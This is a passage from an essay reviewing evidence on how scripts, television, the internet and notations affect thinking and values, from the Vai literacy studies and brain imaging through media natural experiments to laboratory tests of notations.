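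Cole and his colleagues doubted that even these differences reflected a general ability. They compared schooling with learning carpentry. A carpenter learns to measure and to coordinate hand and eye, but nobody would expect that to make him a skilled electrician or a ballet dancer.

### Three scripts among the Vai

Scribner and Cole needed a place where people learned to read without going to school. They found one among the Vai, rice farmers on the north-west coast of Liberia, who had invented their own script about 150 years earlier. Each of its roughly 200 characters stands for a syllable. Some Vai also read Arabic or English, and they learned each script in a different way.

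| Script | How people learned it | Main uses | Distinctive advantage in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vai | From a friend or relative, in two weeks to two months | Letters, accounts and family records | Explaining a game, understanding speech broken into syllables, and explaining faults of grammar |
| Arabic | In Qur'anic schools, by reciting verses | Prayer and religious study | Remembering a growing list of words in order |
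| English | In government and mission schools, mostly outside Vai country | Government and the modern economy | Most of the general tests, especially explaining an answer |

LCHC reported that about 20 per cent of the Vai people surveyed could read Vai, 16 per cent some Arabic and 6 per cent English. Some men knew two or three of the scripts. Readers and non-readers of Vai farmed the same land and lived in much the same way, so the comparison was unusually fair.

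Scribner and Cole gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. The first tests covered memory, sorting and verbal reasoning, and included tasks like Greenfield's. People with more schooling did better, but readers of Vai did no better than people who couldn't read at all, and readers of Arabic had no general advantage either. In *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*, a review of Scribner and Cole's 1981 book, Spinuzzi (2018) notes that only living in a town was consistently associated with sorting by category.

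The researchers also tested whether literacy makes people more aware of language without improving their reasoning in general. They asked people to define words, reason through syllogisms, distinguish an object from its name and explain what was wrong with faulty sentences. Readers of Vai were consistently better only at explaining the faults. People who did well on one test were hardly more likely to do well on another, so there was little sign of a single awareness of language. But the researchers had seen men argue over whether a phrase was proper Vai when writing or receiving letters.

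After a year, Scribner and Cole stopped borrowing tests from theories and began to design them around what people did with each script. Readers of Vai exchanged between one and forty letters a month, and a good letter begins by telling the recipient what it is about. So the researchers taught people a simple racing game played on a board, then had them explain it without the board, both to a listener who didn't know it and in a dictated letter. Readers of Vai included far more of the necessary information than non-readers, and nearly always began by saying what kind of game it was. They did so in speech as well as in the letter, so the skill had carried over to a task without any writing. Secondary-school students gave the most information, followed by readers of Vai, readers of Arabic and non-readers.

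Another test was based on how people read Vai. The script is hard to read because it has no spaces between words and no marks for tone, so readers say the syllables aloud in different ways until they form words. The researchers played recordings of sentences spoken one syllable every two seconds, and experienced readers of Vai understood and repeated them better than anyone else. When the recordings paused between whole words instead, readers of Vai had no special advantage. LCHC also describes picture puzzles in which words combine to make a new one, as the Vai words for "chicken" and "paddle" make the word for "waterside". Readers of Vai were very good at these, though non-readers solved about half of them.

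For readers of Arabic, the researchers designed a test that imitated the way boys learn the Qur'an. They added one word at a time to a list until people had to repeat sixteen words in order. English students did best, but readers of Arabic beat both readers of Vai and non-readers. The readers of Arabic had no advantage in retelling a story or in remembering words in any order. Most of them had learned to recite and even copy the Qur'an without understanding Arabic, and this improved their memory only for that kind of task.

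Nobody assigned these scripts at random, and the men who took up Vai may have been more curious or talkative than their neighbours, which could explain some of their advantage in describing the game. But if cleverer men had chosen to read, they should have done better on every task. Their advantages instead matched each script's everyday use, which selection can't easily explain. Selection is harder to rule out for the English students, who did well on most tasks and had stayed in school for years.

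The advantages were also limited. Some non-readers scored highly on every test, and Scribner and Cole did not know whether letter-writers communicated any better outside the experiments. They saw literacy as a set of practices, each of which trains the skills it uses. They added that where people use writing for many purposes, these skills may become broad enough to look like a general ability.

The results are weaker evidence against the claim about alphabets, since the Vai script is a syllabary. The people who read English, which uses an alphabet, had all been to school, and few readers of Arabic understood what they read. Vai readers also had almost no essays or persuasive writing, and seldom saw texts by other people except letters. Goody and Watt could therefore argue that the Vai lacked the kind of literacy they meant. But they would then have to attribute the change in thinking to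 a particular kind of text and the habit of criticising it, rather than to writing itself.

### Literate and illiterate brains

Brain imaging shows more clearly what the script itself changes. In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten were illiterate, 22 had never attended school as children but had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned at school. Including adults who had learned to read without childhood schooling let the researchers separate the effects of reading from those of schooling, as Scribner and Cole had done with the Vai.

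The largest differences were in the visual word form area, a small region towards the back of the left side of the brain. The better someone read, the more strongly this area responded to written words. This was also true among the 32 adults who had not been to school, so the stronger response did not require childhood schooling. Readers also had a stronger response to speech in a region that processes speech sounds.

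Reading is too recent an invention for people to have evolved a brain region for it, so Dehaene and colleagues expected it to take over areas that had served other purposes, perhaps impairing those functions. They found that the area that responds to written words responded slightly less to faces in readers, but the areas that responded most to faces were unaffected. Some responses to faces and houses were stronger in the better readers, but these were more closely associated with living in town or the country than with literacy, much as sorting by category had been among the Vai.

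To find out which difference came first, other researchers have scanned people before and after they learned to read. *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research* (2021) describes an illiterate adult whose word area at first responded equally to words, faces and checkerboards. Its response to words grew steadily as the person's reading improved. In *The emergence of the visual word form* (2018), Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times, before and during their first year at school. A region for words appeared within months, while responses to other kinds of picture stayed largely the same.

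Adults can change quickly too. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, studied women, nearly all in their thirties, in two villages in northern India who spent six months learning to read and write Hindi. Activity in the visual cortex became more closely linked with activity in deeper parts of the brain that help direct the eyes and attention. The teaching may have to be intensive. *Training-related changes in early visual processing of functionally illiterate adults* (2013) followed Germans who had been to school but read poorly. The brain's early electrical response to words grew in 20 people on an intensive course, but not in ten on an ordinary one.

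The best causal evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (2024). The researchers gave five-year-olds lessons in either reading or spoken language, and measured their brains' responses to text, faces and objects before and after. The visual cortex changed differently in the two groups, and since both received teaching and attention, the difference must come from what they learned. There was no clear trade-off between responses to text and responses to faces or objects, so the predicted loss either doesn't occur at this early stage or is too small to detect.

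### Learning a script and learning to reason

The brain studies strongly support the first step of Kay's argument, that people have to internalise a medium before they can receive a message through it. A reader's visual system learns to recognise letters without effort, and this happens in unschooled adults who learn to read as well as in children. Literacy also affects perception. The difference between left and right hardly matters for most objects, but readers have to tell "b" from "d", and *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal* (2018) suggests that literacy helps people distinguish letters and words from their mirror images.

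Even skills closely related to reading may depend partly on school. *Reading and phonological awareness in Africa* (Alcock, Ngorosho and Jukes, 2017) retested 85 children after two years. More of the unschooled children could now read, but their ability to pick out the sounds within words had not generally improved, and schooling independently predicted that ability.

None of this shows that readers reason differently. Practising any skill for months is likely to change the brain, whether or not it improves logic. In the main visual test of the 2010 study, the volunteers only had to watch for a star among the pictures. In another part, they did simple sums. When the instructions were spoken, the usual regions for calculation responded in the same way whether or not a person could read. This was a check that everyone had understood and hardly a test of reasoning, but it gives no sign that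 the illiterate volunteers calculated in a different, oral way.

The Vai study remains the fairest test of reasoning in readers and non-readers. Its results had been in print for nearly thirty years when Kay appealed to anthropologists, in 2007, to support his view of literacy. On this evidence, learning the script gave people the skills they used in reading and writing it, while the ability to sort by category and to argue from someone else's premises came with school or town life. School combines reading with explaining, classifying and answering odd questions, and nobody has yet fully separated their effects. Kay could still be right that years of reading and writing arguments improve reasoning. If so, a debating club might have some of the same benefits, since Scribner and Cole expected spoken practice to help too.

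The Vai case also gives little support to the claim about society. After a century and a half with their own script, the Vai still farmed, traded and taught their children much as their neighbours did, and Scribner and Cole judged that writing had little effect on any of this. People used the script mainly for letters to relatives, which could be very useful to them without changing their institutions. Only a minority could read, and nobody published books for them, so Vai writing never became a mass medium as print did in the Reformation.

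The scans and puzzles didn't measure values, meaning what people wanted or approved of. Vai men told the researchers that they liked letters because a secret was safer in a letter than with a messenger, and some kept journals in the hope that later generations would remember them. Writing served those wishes, but people without writing also have secrets and care about their reputations. LCHC suspected that the lasting effects of school included changed values and a better ability to deal with institutions such as health services, and it credits later work by Robert LeVine and his colleagues with confirming this. But a mother who has learned to get what she needs from a clinic may want the same things for her child as a mother who hasn't.

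## Places that got television or the internet first

When television and the internet spread, governments already counted births and votes, and schools tested their pupils. Economists can therefore study the arrival of either in much more detail than they can the arrival of the printing press. They can also study values, which the tests of readers and non-readers did not measure.

Television and the internet reached some places before others. Suppose one town gets a television station in 1950 and another gets one in 1955. Over those five years, the average school test score rises from 60 to 63 in the first town and from 50 to 55 in the second. The first town gained two points less, so we estimate that television lowered its average score by two points. The ten-point gap at the start doesn't affect the estimate, because the comparison uses only the changes.

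The calculation assumes that both towns would have improved equally without television. That would be wrong if the second town had also hired better teachers. Researchers can check whether the towns were already diverging before 1950, but not whether something else happened in 1950. The comparison also ends in 1955, when both towns have television. Researchers looking for effects that take decades have to follow people who were children when only one town had television.

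Even a fair comparison measures all the effects of getting television, including those of the programmes and those of the medium itself. The effects of the medium are the ones that would have appeared whatever was on, and McLuhan's thesis, which Kay adopted, is only about these. But a medium can also affect people simply by taking up their time.

### Television and children's test scores

The United States had an accidental delay of this kind. From September 1948 to April 1952, the Federal Communications Commission stopped licensing new television stations while it worked out how to prevent interference. Cities next in line for a station had to wait, regardless of how good their schools were.

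Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008), in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, combined the dates when television stations opened with a national survey of schools from 1965. The survey had tested more than 300,000 pupils aged 11, 14 and 17, according to Tonn (2006), in *Television and Achievement*. The 17-year-olds had television before starting school only if they lived in a city that got it early, while most of the 11-year-olds had it before starting school wherever they lived. Gentzkow and Shapiro could therefore compare older and younger pupils in the same city and check whether the gap between them differed in cities that got television late.

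They estimated that each extra year of television before school raised later test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil in the middle of a class of 100 up about one place. They ruled out harm greater than about 0.03 standard deviations a year, so three years of early television could have lowered that pupil by at most four places. The gains in reading and general knowledge were largest for children whose families did not speak English at home, whose mothers had not finished high school, or who were not white.

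This is good evidence that early television did not seriously damage schoolwork. It doesn't fully answer Kay, because nearly all these pupils had lived with television for years by 1965. The study compares pupils who got television earlier with those who got it later, and includes none who grew up without it. The tests also didn't measure whether pupils could follow a long argument, which was closer to Kay's worry.

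Italian children who got commercial television early seem to have fared worse. Silvio Berlusconi's network, Mediaset, spread across the country in the early 1980s, and he first ran for office in 1994. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) found that people with early access to the network were more likely to vote for his party that year and in the next four elections. An earlier draft, *Voting Alone?* (2013), put the difference between municipalities at 1 to 2 percentage points. The researchers compared places at similar distances from a transmitter, some of which had the signal blocked by hills.

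People who had grown up with Mediaset also scored lower on cognitive tests as adults and were less involved in civic life. Durante and colleagues concluded that both made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populist rhetoric. But the effect on voting was also strong among elderly people, who had finished school decades before Mediaset existed. Many of them became loyal viewers and later watched the network's news programmes, which favoured its owner. The voting results are therefore weak evidence about how television affects children's thinking, and the cognitive tests covered far fewer people than the elections did.

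Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, explain the voting differently. They think entertainment programmes passed on values and a view of the world. If they are right, the voting is evidence for the claim about values. Both explanations concern what Mediaset broadcast.

The American and Italian results conflict less than they seem to. American families were getting their first television set, while Italians had been watching the public broadcaster, RAI, since 1954, and Mediaset gave them more channels. Durante and colleagues noted in a 2015 draft that Mediaset showed nothing but light entertainment before 1985. A child in an immigrant family in Chicago in 1950 may have heard more English from the television than from anyone at home, whereas an Italian child in 1983 may have watched cartoons instead of reading or watching something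 more instructive on RAI.

"Television, Cognitive Ability, and High School Completion" (2019), by Øystein Hernæs, Simen Markussen and Knut Røed, supports this explanation with evidence from Norway, where cable television spread unevenly in the 1980s. More commercial television in childhood lowered boys' scores on ability tests and made them less likely to finish high school. The harm appeared to be greatest for boys with well-educated parents, presumably because television replaced more beneficial activities in their homes.

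A good programme can have the opposite effect. Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine (2019) studied *Sesame Street*, which began in 1969. Many local stations carried it on frequencies that older sets received badly or not at all. Children in places with good reception were more likely to be in the right school year for their age, although the evidence on their later education was unclear. Almost every American home already had a television, so the children differed in which programmes they could watch, and this is an effect of content.

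### The hours that television took

Kay complained that television displaces media that carry important ideas better. The economist Matthew Gentzkow found evidence of this in "Television and Voter Turnout" (2006), which used the same staggered opening of American stations. Fewer people voted once television arrived, and he estimated that it accounted for a quarter to a half of the fall in turnout since the 1950s. He thought this was most likely because viewers gave up newspapers and radio, which covered politics more fully, especially local politics.

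An older study looked at a small Canadian town that had no television until 1973 because it lay in a valley with poor reception. The psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams, who called the town Notel, and her colleagues tested people there just before television arrived and again two years later, and compared them with people in two similar towns that already had it. Before television, young children in Notel read more fluently and scored higher on a test of creative thinking than those in the other towns, but two years later these advantages had largely gone. By then, adults in Notel also took less part in community activities.

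Notel comes closer than the other cases to showing television's effect, because the town went from no television to one public channel. But it was only one town, and a change of teacher or the closure of a sports club could have produced some of the same results. Reading fluency takes practice, so the children may simply have practised less. That would support Kay's complaint about lost hours, but not his view that television makes people think in a more "tribal" way.

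Benjamin Olken found something similar in Indonesia. His 2009 paper "Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?" compared villages whose reception differed because of mountains or because private channels reached them at different times. Where reception was better, people spent more time watching and listening, joined in fewer social activities and said they trusted others less. Yet the way villages were run did not measurably change. Village meetings discussed as much, and corruption in road-building projects was no worse.

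Kay was probably right that television's effects come partly from what it replaces. Television was worse for newspaper readers and for Norwegian boys with good libraries at home than for children with little else to learn from, so "pernicious" is too sweeping.

### Soap operas and cable television

Brazil provides some of the best evidence that particular programmes can affect how people live. Its evening soap operas, called *novelas*, drew huge audiences from every social class, and one network, Globo, made nearly all of them. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) used the fact that Globo reached different parts of the country at different times. In census data from 1970 to 1991, women in areas with a Globo signal had fewer children. In a given year they were about 5 per cent less likely to give birth, roughly the difference the researchers would expect from an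 extra year and a half of schooling.

Writers did not intend the *novelas* to promote small families. They found small casts easier to handle, and their heroines were often rich, busy or in love with the wrong man. In 1970 the average Brazilian woman was having nearly six children, but in the 115 *novelas* the researchers examined, 72 per cent of the leading female characters under fifty had none and another 21 per cent had one.

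Globo may have expanded into areas where birth rates were about to fall anyway. La Ferrara and colleagues found no sign of this, but electricity, clinics and jobs in towns were spreading at the same time, and no check can rule out all of them as causes. Fertility also fell by about half over the period, so *novelas* can explain only a small part of the decline.

Baby names make the study more convincing. Where people could receive Globo, there was about a one-in-three chance that the twenty most popular names for newborns included the name of a main character from that year's *novelas*. Elsewhere the chance was under one in ten. A new clinic might also affect births, but it would not lead parents to name children after *novela* characters. A rival network that broadcast mostly imported programmes had no comparable effect on births, which also suggests that the stories mattered more than having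 a television.

The drop in births does not prove that values changed. It was largest among poorer women and women in the middle or late part of their childbearing years, so many of them were probably deciding to stop after several children. The *novelas* may have made some women want a smaller family, but others may have wanted one already and found it easier to tell a husband or mother-in-law once their neighbours were also watching small, prosperous families every night.

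Radio soap operas can also change behavior. In the 1990s, Tanzania's government broadcast a radio serial about family planning everywhere except the area around Dodoma, where it began two years later. Everett Rogers, Peter Vaughan and their colleagues reported that contraceptive use rose more in the areas with the serial, then rose in Dodoma when the serial began there. If similar stories on radio and television produce similar changes, the form of either medium has little to do with those changes.

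In *The Power of TV*, Jensen and Oster (2007) surveyed women's attitudes in 180 Indian villages over three years as cable television spread. Where it arrived, women reported more say in household decisions, accepted fewer reasons for a husband to beat his wife and were less likely to want their next child to be a boy. More girls went to school, and women had fewer births, mainly because they waited longer between them. Some of the changes were as large as the difference associated with five more years of education.

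Many of these villages already had state television, so cable mainly added new channels. NBER's *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007) links the change to programmes that showed other ways of life. In popular serials, for example, city women had jobs, handled money and argued with their husbands.

The estimates depend on the 21 villages that gained cable during the study, far fewer than the total, because most villages either had it throughout or never got it. Women's answers may also have changed more than their opinions. A woman who has watched city people condemn wife-beating on television may learn what an educated interviewer hopes to hear and say it, whatever she thinks. This can't explain the fall in births, but that fall is better evidence of a change in behaviour than of a change in attitudes.

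Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the same data and reproduced most of the results, but found no effect on women with no education. When they combined the survey questions to follow theory more closely, the effect on attitudes to violence shrank and the effect on women's autonomy weakened. They also found errors in how the original study measured school enrolment, and doubted that the sample was large enough. Attitudes probably did shift somewhat, but "five years of education" overstates the effect, and the claim about girls' schooling has the weakest support.

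The Brazilian and Indian studies are evidence that television programmes can shape people's values, or at least what they regard as normal. But the network controls those programmes, not the designer of the television set. Kay, who listed equal rights among humanity's hard-won inventions, would presumably have welcomed the effects in both countries.

### Facebook and mobile internet

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other American colleges in batches before opening to the general public in 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared these dates with a long-running survey of students' health. After Facebook reached a college, mental health there worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations on a combined index, relative to colleges that didn't have it yet. More students also said that poor mental health had harmed their academic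 work. Todesco (2022), in *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health*, reports increases of 9 per cent in depression and 12 per cent in generalised anxiety disorder. These increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 students had been depressed before, about 109 would be afterwards.

Harvard and other selective universities joined Facebook first, and community colleges mostly joined later. The comparison is fair only if mental health at these very different places would have changed in the same way without Facebook. Depression at selective universities might have been rising for other reasons, or their students might have become more willing to admit to it. Braghieri and colleagues found no such divergence before Facebook arrived, which is reassuring but doesn't show what would have happened in 2005 without it.

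Early Facebook was very different from today's social media. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that it had profiles and lists of friends but no content feed and no general photo sharing. It is therefore risky to apply the result to TikTok, where a recommendation system chooses videos by strangers. The study does tell us something about design, because early Facebook carried almost no professional content. Students saw one another's profiles, and Braghieri and colleagues found signs that the harm came from unfavourable comparisons with other people. A site that makes it easy to compare oneself with everyone on campus will encourage such comparisons whatever a particular profile contains. Of all the studies here, this one comes nearest to finding an effect of the medium itself, but the effect was on mood, and Kay's argument was about thinking.

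Mobile internet has a clearer link with public opinion. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, matched surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries to maps of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary web use. Between 2008 and 2017, approval of government fell as 3G coverage grew, by several percentage points when a region went from no coverage to full coverage. Older mobile networks, which carried calls and texts but were of little use for browsing, had no such effect.

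Phone companies usually build first where customers are rich or numerous, so Guriev and colleagues also used lightning as an instrumental variable. Frequent strikes damage equipment and slow the spread of a network, but they should not affect opinions of the government in any other way. Lightning has some of the same weakness as distance from Mainz, which the researchers reduce by comparing changes within each region. Neighbouring regions with similar weather can still share a bad harvest or an unpopular president.

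The effect of 3G appeared only in countries that did not censor the internet, and it was stronger where the government censored newspapers and television. After leaks such as the Panama Papers, which exposed secret offshore companies, people with 3G became more likely to think their government was corrupt. In the few countries with the least corruption, Guriev and colleagues found that 3G raised approval instead. Much of the change therefore seems to come from people learning facts that their leaders had hidden. Their opinion of the government changed, but they may have disapproved of corruption just as strongly before.

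That explanation is incomplete, because in Europe parties in power lost votes as 3G spread, but only populist opposition parties gained. Other opposition parties could also have campaigned against corruption. FREE Policy Briefs' *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet* (2021) describes both a hopeful view of the mobile internet, as a way to expose abuses and organise protests, and a gloomier one, as a channel for false news. Short, angry messages may spread more easily on phones than detailed budget proposals. If so, the form of the medium matters too, but the study doesn't measure that separately.

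### Australia's under-16 restrictions

On 10 December 2025 Australia began to require ten large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. This should allow researchers to test what happens when a whole age group loses a technology it has grown used to, rather than gaining a new one.

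So far, most of the children have kept using the restricted platforms. *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first evaluation by the regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again about three months after. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, but the share who had used one in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Children also used messaging services and online games more often than before.

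Sleep, self-esteem, distress and general wellbeing did not change, and nearly two thirds of the children said the law had made no difference to them. We can learn very little about the effects of social media from these results, because so few children had stopped using it. The survey also had no comparison group. Children reported more homework at the second survey, for instance, but the first had run into the summer holidays.

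*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared teenagers under 16, whom the law covers, with those over 16, whom it does not. Teenagers just below and just above 16 are otherwise much alike, so a sudden jump in social media use at 16 would be evidence of the law's effect. Among the 408 adolescents who answered again after three months, the researchers found no clear jump in daily use or hours. More than 85 per cent of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms.

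The sample was large enough to detect only a dramatic effect, such as a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use. Away from the cut-off, daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among those aged 14 and 15, and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16. The law may have contributed to that difference, but the sample was too small to establish whether it did. Some participants just over 16 at the second survey had been under 16 in December, so the law had covered them for part of the time. Many teenagers on either side of the cut-off are also friends.

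Bans also meet resistance that a new television station does not. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, surveyed 365 young Australians in the six weeks before the ban took effect, and 75 per cent of those who used social media planned to keep using it. Those who had started younger reported more anxiety and depression, but children who were already anxious may have gone online earlier.

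Children's beliefs about what other children do did change. eSafety found that the share of children who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 per cent, a much larger drop than the one in actual use. Fewer children thought that those without it were missing out, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. News coverage and talk at school could have caused these changes even if no accounts had closed. The changes were also in beliefs about other people, while parents' support for the law, which is closer to a value, stayed at about 68 per cent.

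Stricter enforcement would make the Australian law a more interesting experiment. Geraghty and Goldstein (2026) point out in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?* that the law bars accounts but not viewing. A 14-year-old could still watch YouTube without logging in, but could not comment, and YouTube could not build a personal feed. The child would keep many of the same videos but lose some of the features that distinguish social media from television. This would separate the effects of content from those of the medium better than any of the television studies could. eSafety plans to keep surveying the children until late 2027, and Bilston and colleagues will also track cognition over four surveys, according to *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (2026). Researchers in both projects can't learn much about life without an account until the platforms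 close more children's accounts.

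## Laboratory tests of notations, programming languages and search engines

In a laboratory, a researcher can choose which volunteers get a tool, take it away an hour later and test them again. Such tests suit claims about notations and programming languages well, because the researcher can change the notation and keep the problem the same.

### Iverson on notation and Dijkstra on BASIC

Kenneth Iverson, a Canadian computer scientist, designed a notation for writing and teaching called APL, which later became a programming language. In his Turing Award lecture, *Notation as a Tool of Thought* (1979), he argued that a language could combine the brevity of mathematical notation with the precision of a program that a computer can run. He quoted the philosopher A. N. Whitehead, who thought that a good notation frees the brain from unnecessary work so it can take on harder problems.

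One of Iverson's examples in APL is the expression +/⍳5. Here ⍳5 produces the list 1 2 3 4 5, and +/ adds up the list, giving 15. In BASIC, a programmer would usually set a running total to zero, then loop five times, adding the next number each time. The APL expression needs no explicit loop or running total. It also suggests other calculations, since ×/⍳5 multiplies the same numbers and gives 120.

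Iverson then used the list to find a shortcut. Adding 1 2 3 4 5 to its reverse, 5 4 3 2 1, gives five sixes, or 30, which is twice the sum of the list. The sum of the first N numbers is therefore N × (N + 1) ÷ 2. APL makes this argument very short, but the trick is much older, and Iverson also drew it with rows of dots. He gave examples of what the notation could do but did not compare people who had learned it with people who hadn't.

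The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra claimed that it was practically impossible to teach good programming to students who had already met BASIC, and that they were "mentally mutilated beyond hope of regeneration". BASIC was a simple language for beginners, and its programs often jumped from one numbered line to another, a habit he had long campaigned against. The claim was part of a list in *How do we tell truths that might hurt?* (Dijkstra, 1975). He gave no evidence for it, though he said that nearly all the computing scientists he knew well would agree with nearly everything on the list. He also called APL "a mistake, carried through to perfection". Dijkstra and APL's designer, Kenneth Iverson, both believed that notation affects thought, but they disagreed about whether APL was good for it.

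Iverson's examples mostly concern what people can do while they are using the notation, whereas Dijkstra's claim is about the effects that remain after they stop. The psychologists Gavriel Salomon, David Perkins and Tamar Globerson drew this distinction in 1991, in "Partners in Cognition", and it applies to any tool. For example, a pupil will do long division faster with a calculator, but to find out whether using it has had a lasting effect on her, a teacher has to test her again without it.

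### Does language shape thought?

Iverson also quoted the logician George Boole, who called language "an instrument of human reason". The best-known version of this idea comes from the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf. Around 1940 he argued that speakers of different languages understand the world differently because their grammars divide it up differently. He believed, for instance, that Hopi, a Native American language of Arizona, had no words or grammatical forms that refer directly to what English speakers call time. In 1983 the linguist Ekkehart Malotki published a book documenting many Hopi expressions for time.

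Few linguists now defend the strong form of the hypothesis, that people cannot think what their language has no way to express. A weaker form has better support. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue and dark blue. In 2007 Jonathan Winawer and colleagues asked people which of two blue squares matched a third. Russian speakers answered faster when the two blues had different Russian names, but English speakers did not. The advantage disappeared when the Russian speakers had to rehearse a string of digits silently, but not when they had to remember a visual pattern. Apparently they were using the colour names silently during the task, and rehearsing the digits interfered with this.

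Number words have a larger effect. Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, has no words for exact numbers. Michael Frank and colleagues reported in 2008 that its speakers could exactly match a row of objects when they could pair the items off by eye, but made mistakes when they had to remember how many there were. Later, English speakers made similar mistakes when they had to repeat recorded speech while doing the same tasks. Knowing number words didn't help them much when they couldn't use them.

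These experiments support Iverson more than Dijkstra. Words can help people notice and remember things while the words are in use, but there is little sign that a language permanently limits its speakers. Pirahã speakers could presumably learn to count, as speakers of many other languages have done by borrowing number words from their neighbours.

### One game in two forms

A simple game illustrates the effect of a notation. Two players take turns choosing a digit from 1 to 9, and neither may choose one already taken. The winner is the first to hold three digits that add up to 15. Most people find this quite hard because they have to keep adding up their own digits and their opponent's.

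Only eight sets of three different digits add up to 15. They are 1-5-9, 1-6-8, 2-4-9, 2-5-8, 2-6-7, 3-4-8, 3-5-7 and 4-5-6. It is possible to arrange the digits in a square so that each set forms a straight line:

| 2 | 9 | 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 8 |

The three rows, three columns and two diagonals are exactly the eight winning sets. Choosing a digit is therefore the same as marking a square in noughts and crosses, and any strategy for one game works in the other.

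Suppose Ann takes 2, Ben takes 5, Ann takes 8 and Ben takes 4. Ben now needs 6 to win, so Ann takes it. She holds 2, 6 and 8, and can win next turn with either 7 (2 + 6 + 7) or 1 (1 + 6 + 8). Ben can block only one. On the grid, Ann's three corners and two open lines are easy to see. With a list of digits, Ben has to work out several sums to discover the danger before he chooses 4.

*The Interaction between Perceptual and Cognitive Processes in a Distributed Problem Solving Task* (Zhang, 1993) reports an experiment in which 80 students at Ohio State University each played one of four versions of a game against a computer. The winning sets were lines, sums, shared shapes or shared colours, depending on the version. The computer could not lose, so the students had to learn to draw, and they had up to 50 games to draw ten in a row. The line version was clearly the easiest, the colour version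 came next, and the shape and sum versions were the hardest.

Arithmetic was only part of the difficulty. The computer always opened with a corner, and the only safe reply was the centre, which was the 5 in the number version. Students who saw lines were drawn to the centre because four lines cross there. Students who saw numbers tended to start with a large one, perhaps because it seemed to bring them closer to 15, so they often missed the 5.

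A layout can also suggest bad moves. After taking the centre, students had to choose a side square, but those with the colour version preferred the circles for corners because these contained more colours. In a second experiment, with 60 students, the computer opened with the centre instead, which made a corner the right reply. Every student succeeded, and the colour and shape versions were about as easy as the line version, though the number version was still the hardest. So a notation that helps with one task may mislead people in another that looks almost the same.

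### Oranges, rings and cups of coffee

Objects can also make a problem easier by enforcing its rules. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player has to rearrange three disks on three poles, moving one disk at a time. In *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, Zhang and Norman (1994) used a version with two further rules: a disk may only move to a pole where it will be the largest, and only the largest disk on a pole may move.

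Eighteen students in San Diego solved the puzzle in three forms, in random order. With oranges on plates, they had to remember all the rules. With rings on poles, they could not take a lower ring without first moving the larger one above it, which made one rule impossible to break. With full cups of coffee, they also had a reason not to stand a small cup on a larger one, because the coffee would spill. *The Interaction of Internal and External Representations in a Problem Solving Task* (Zhang, 1991) gives the averages for what appears to be the same experiment.

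| Objects | Rules to remember | Seconds to solve | Moves | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oranges on plates | 3 | 131.0 | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| Rings on poles | 2 | 83.0 | 14.0 | 0.61 |
| Cups of coffee | 1 | 53.9 | 11.4 | 0.22 |

The shortest solution takes seven moves in every form. Students broke only the rules they had to remember, not the ones the objects enforced. Rings and coffee were both easier than oranges, and the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and Norman suggested that having fewer rules to remember left students more attention for planning, which is Whitehead's point about notation.

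In all these results, people had the objects in front of them. The experiment did not test whether students who started with coffee cups later solved puzzles better in their heads. Even while people are using a tool, its effect may fade as they get used to it. Chuah, Zhang and Johnson, in *Distributed Cognition of a Navigational Instrument Display Task*, tested four aircraft displays that showed the same direction and distance information in different ways. Some were easier to use at first, but performance appeared to converge with practice. The researchers warned that the differences might return in a real cockpit, where pilots are busy and short of time.

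### Number systems and the abacus

Arabic and Roman numerals are the usual example of a good notation and a bad one. Most people would much rather multiply 73 by 27 than LXXIII by XXVII. *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems* (Zhang and Norman, 1993) explained this by analysing the steps. The positions of the 7 in 73 and the 2 in 27 show that both digits stand for tens. A person multiplying them needs to remember only that 7 times 2 is 14, and can see from the positions that their product is 14 hundreds. In Roman numerals, the shape of each symbol conveys both how many and of what size, so the reader must rely on memory to separate the two.

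This account of multiplication is plausible, but it comes from analysis rather than an experiment. Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis (2025), in *Learning Number Notations*, point out that most claims about the efficiency of number systems rest on similar reasoning. They taught 204 adults an invented system with three symbols. For half the adults, each symbol kept the same value wherever it stood, as X does in Roman numerals. For the other half, its value depended on its position, as in Arabic numerals. Without being told the rules, the volunteers watched the first twelve numbers appear in order sixty times, and then had to say which of two numbers was larger.

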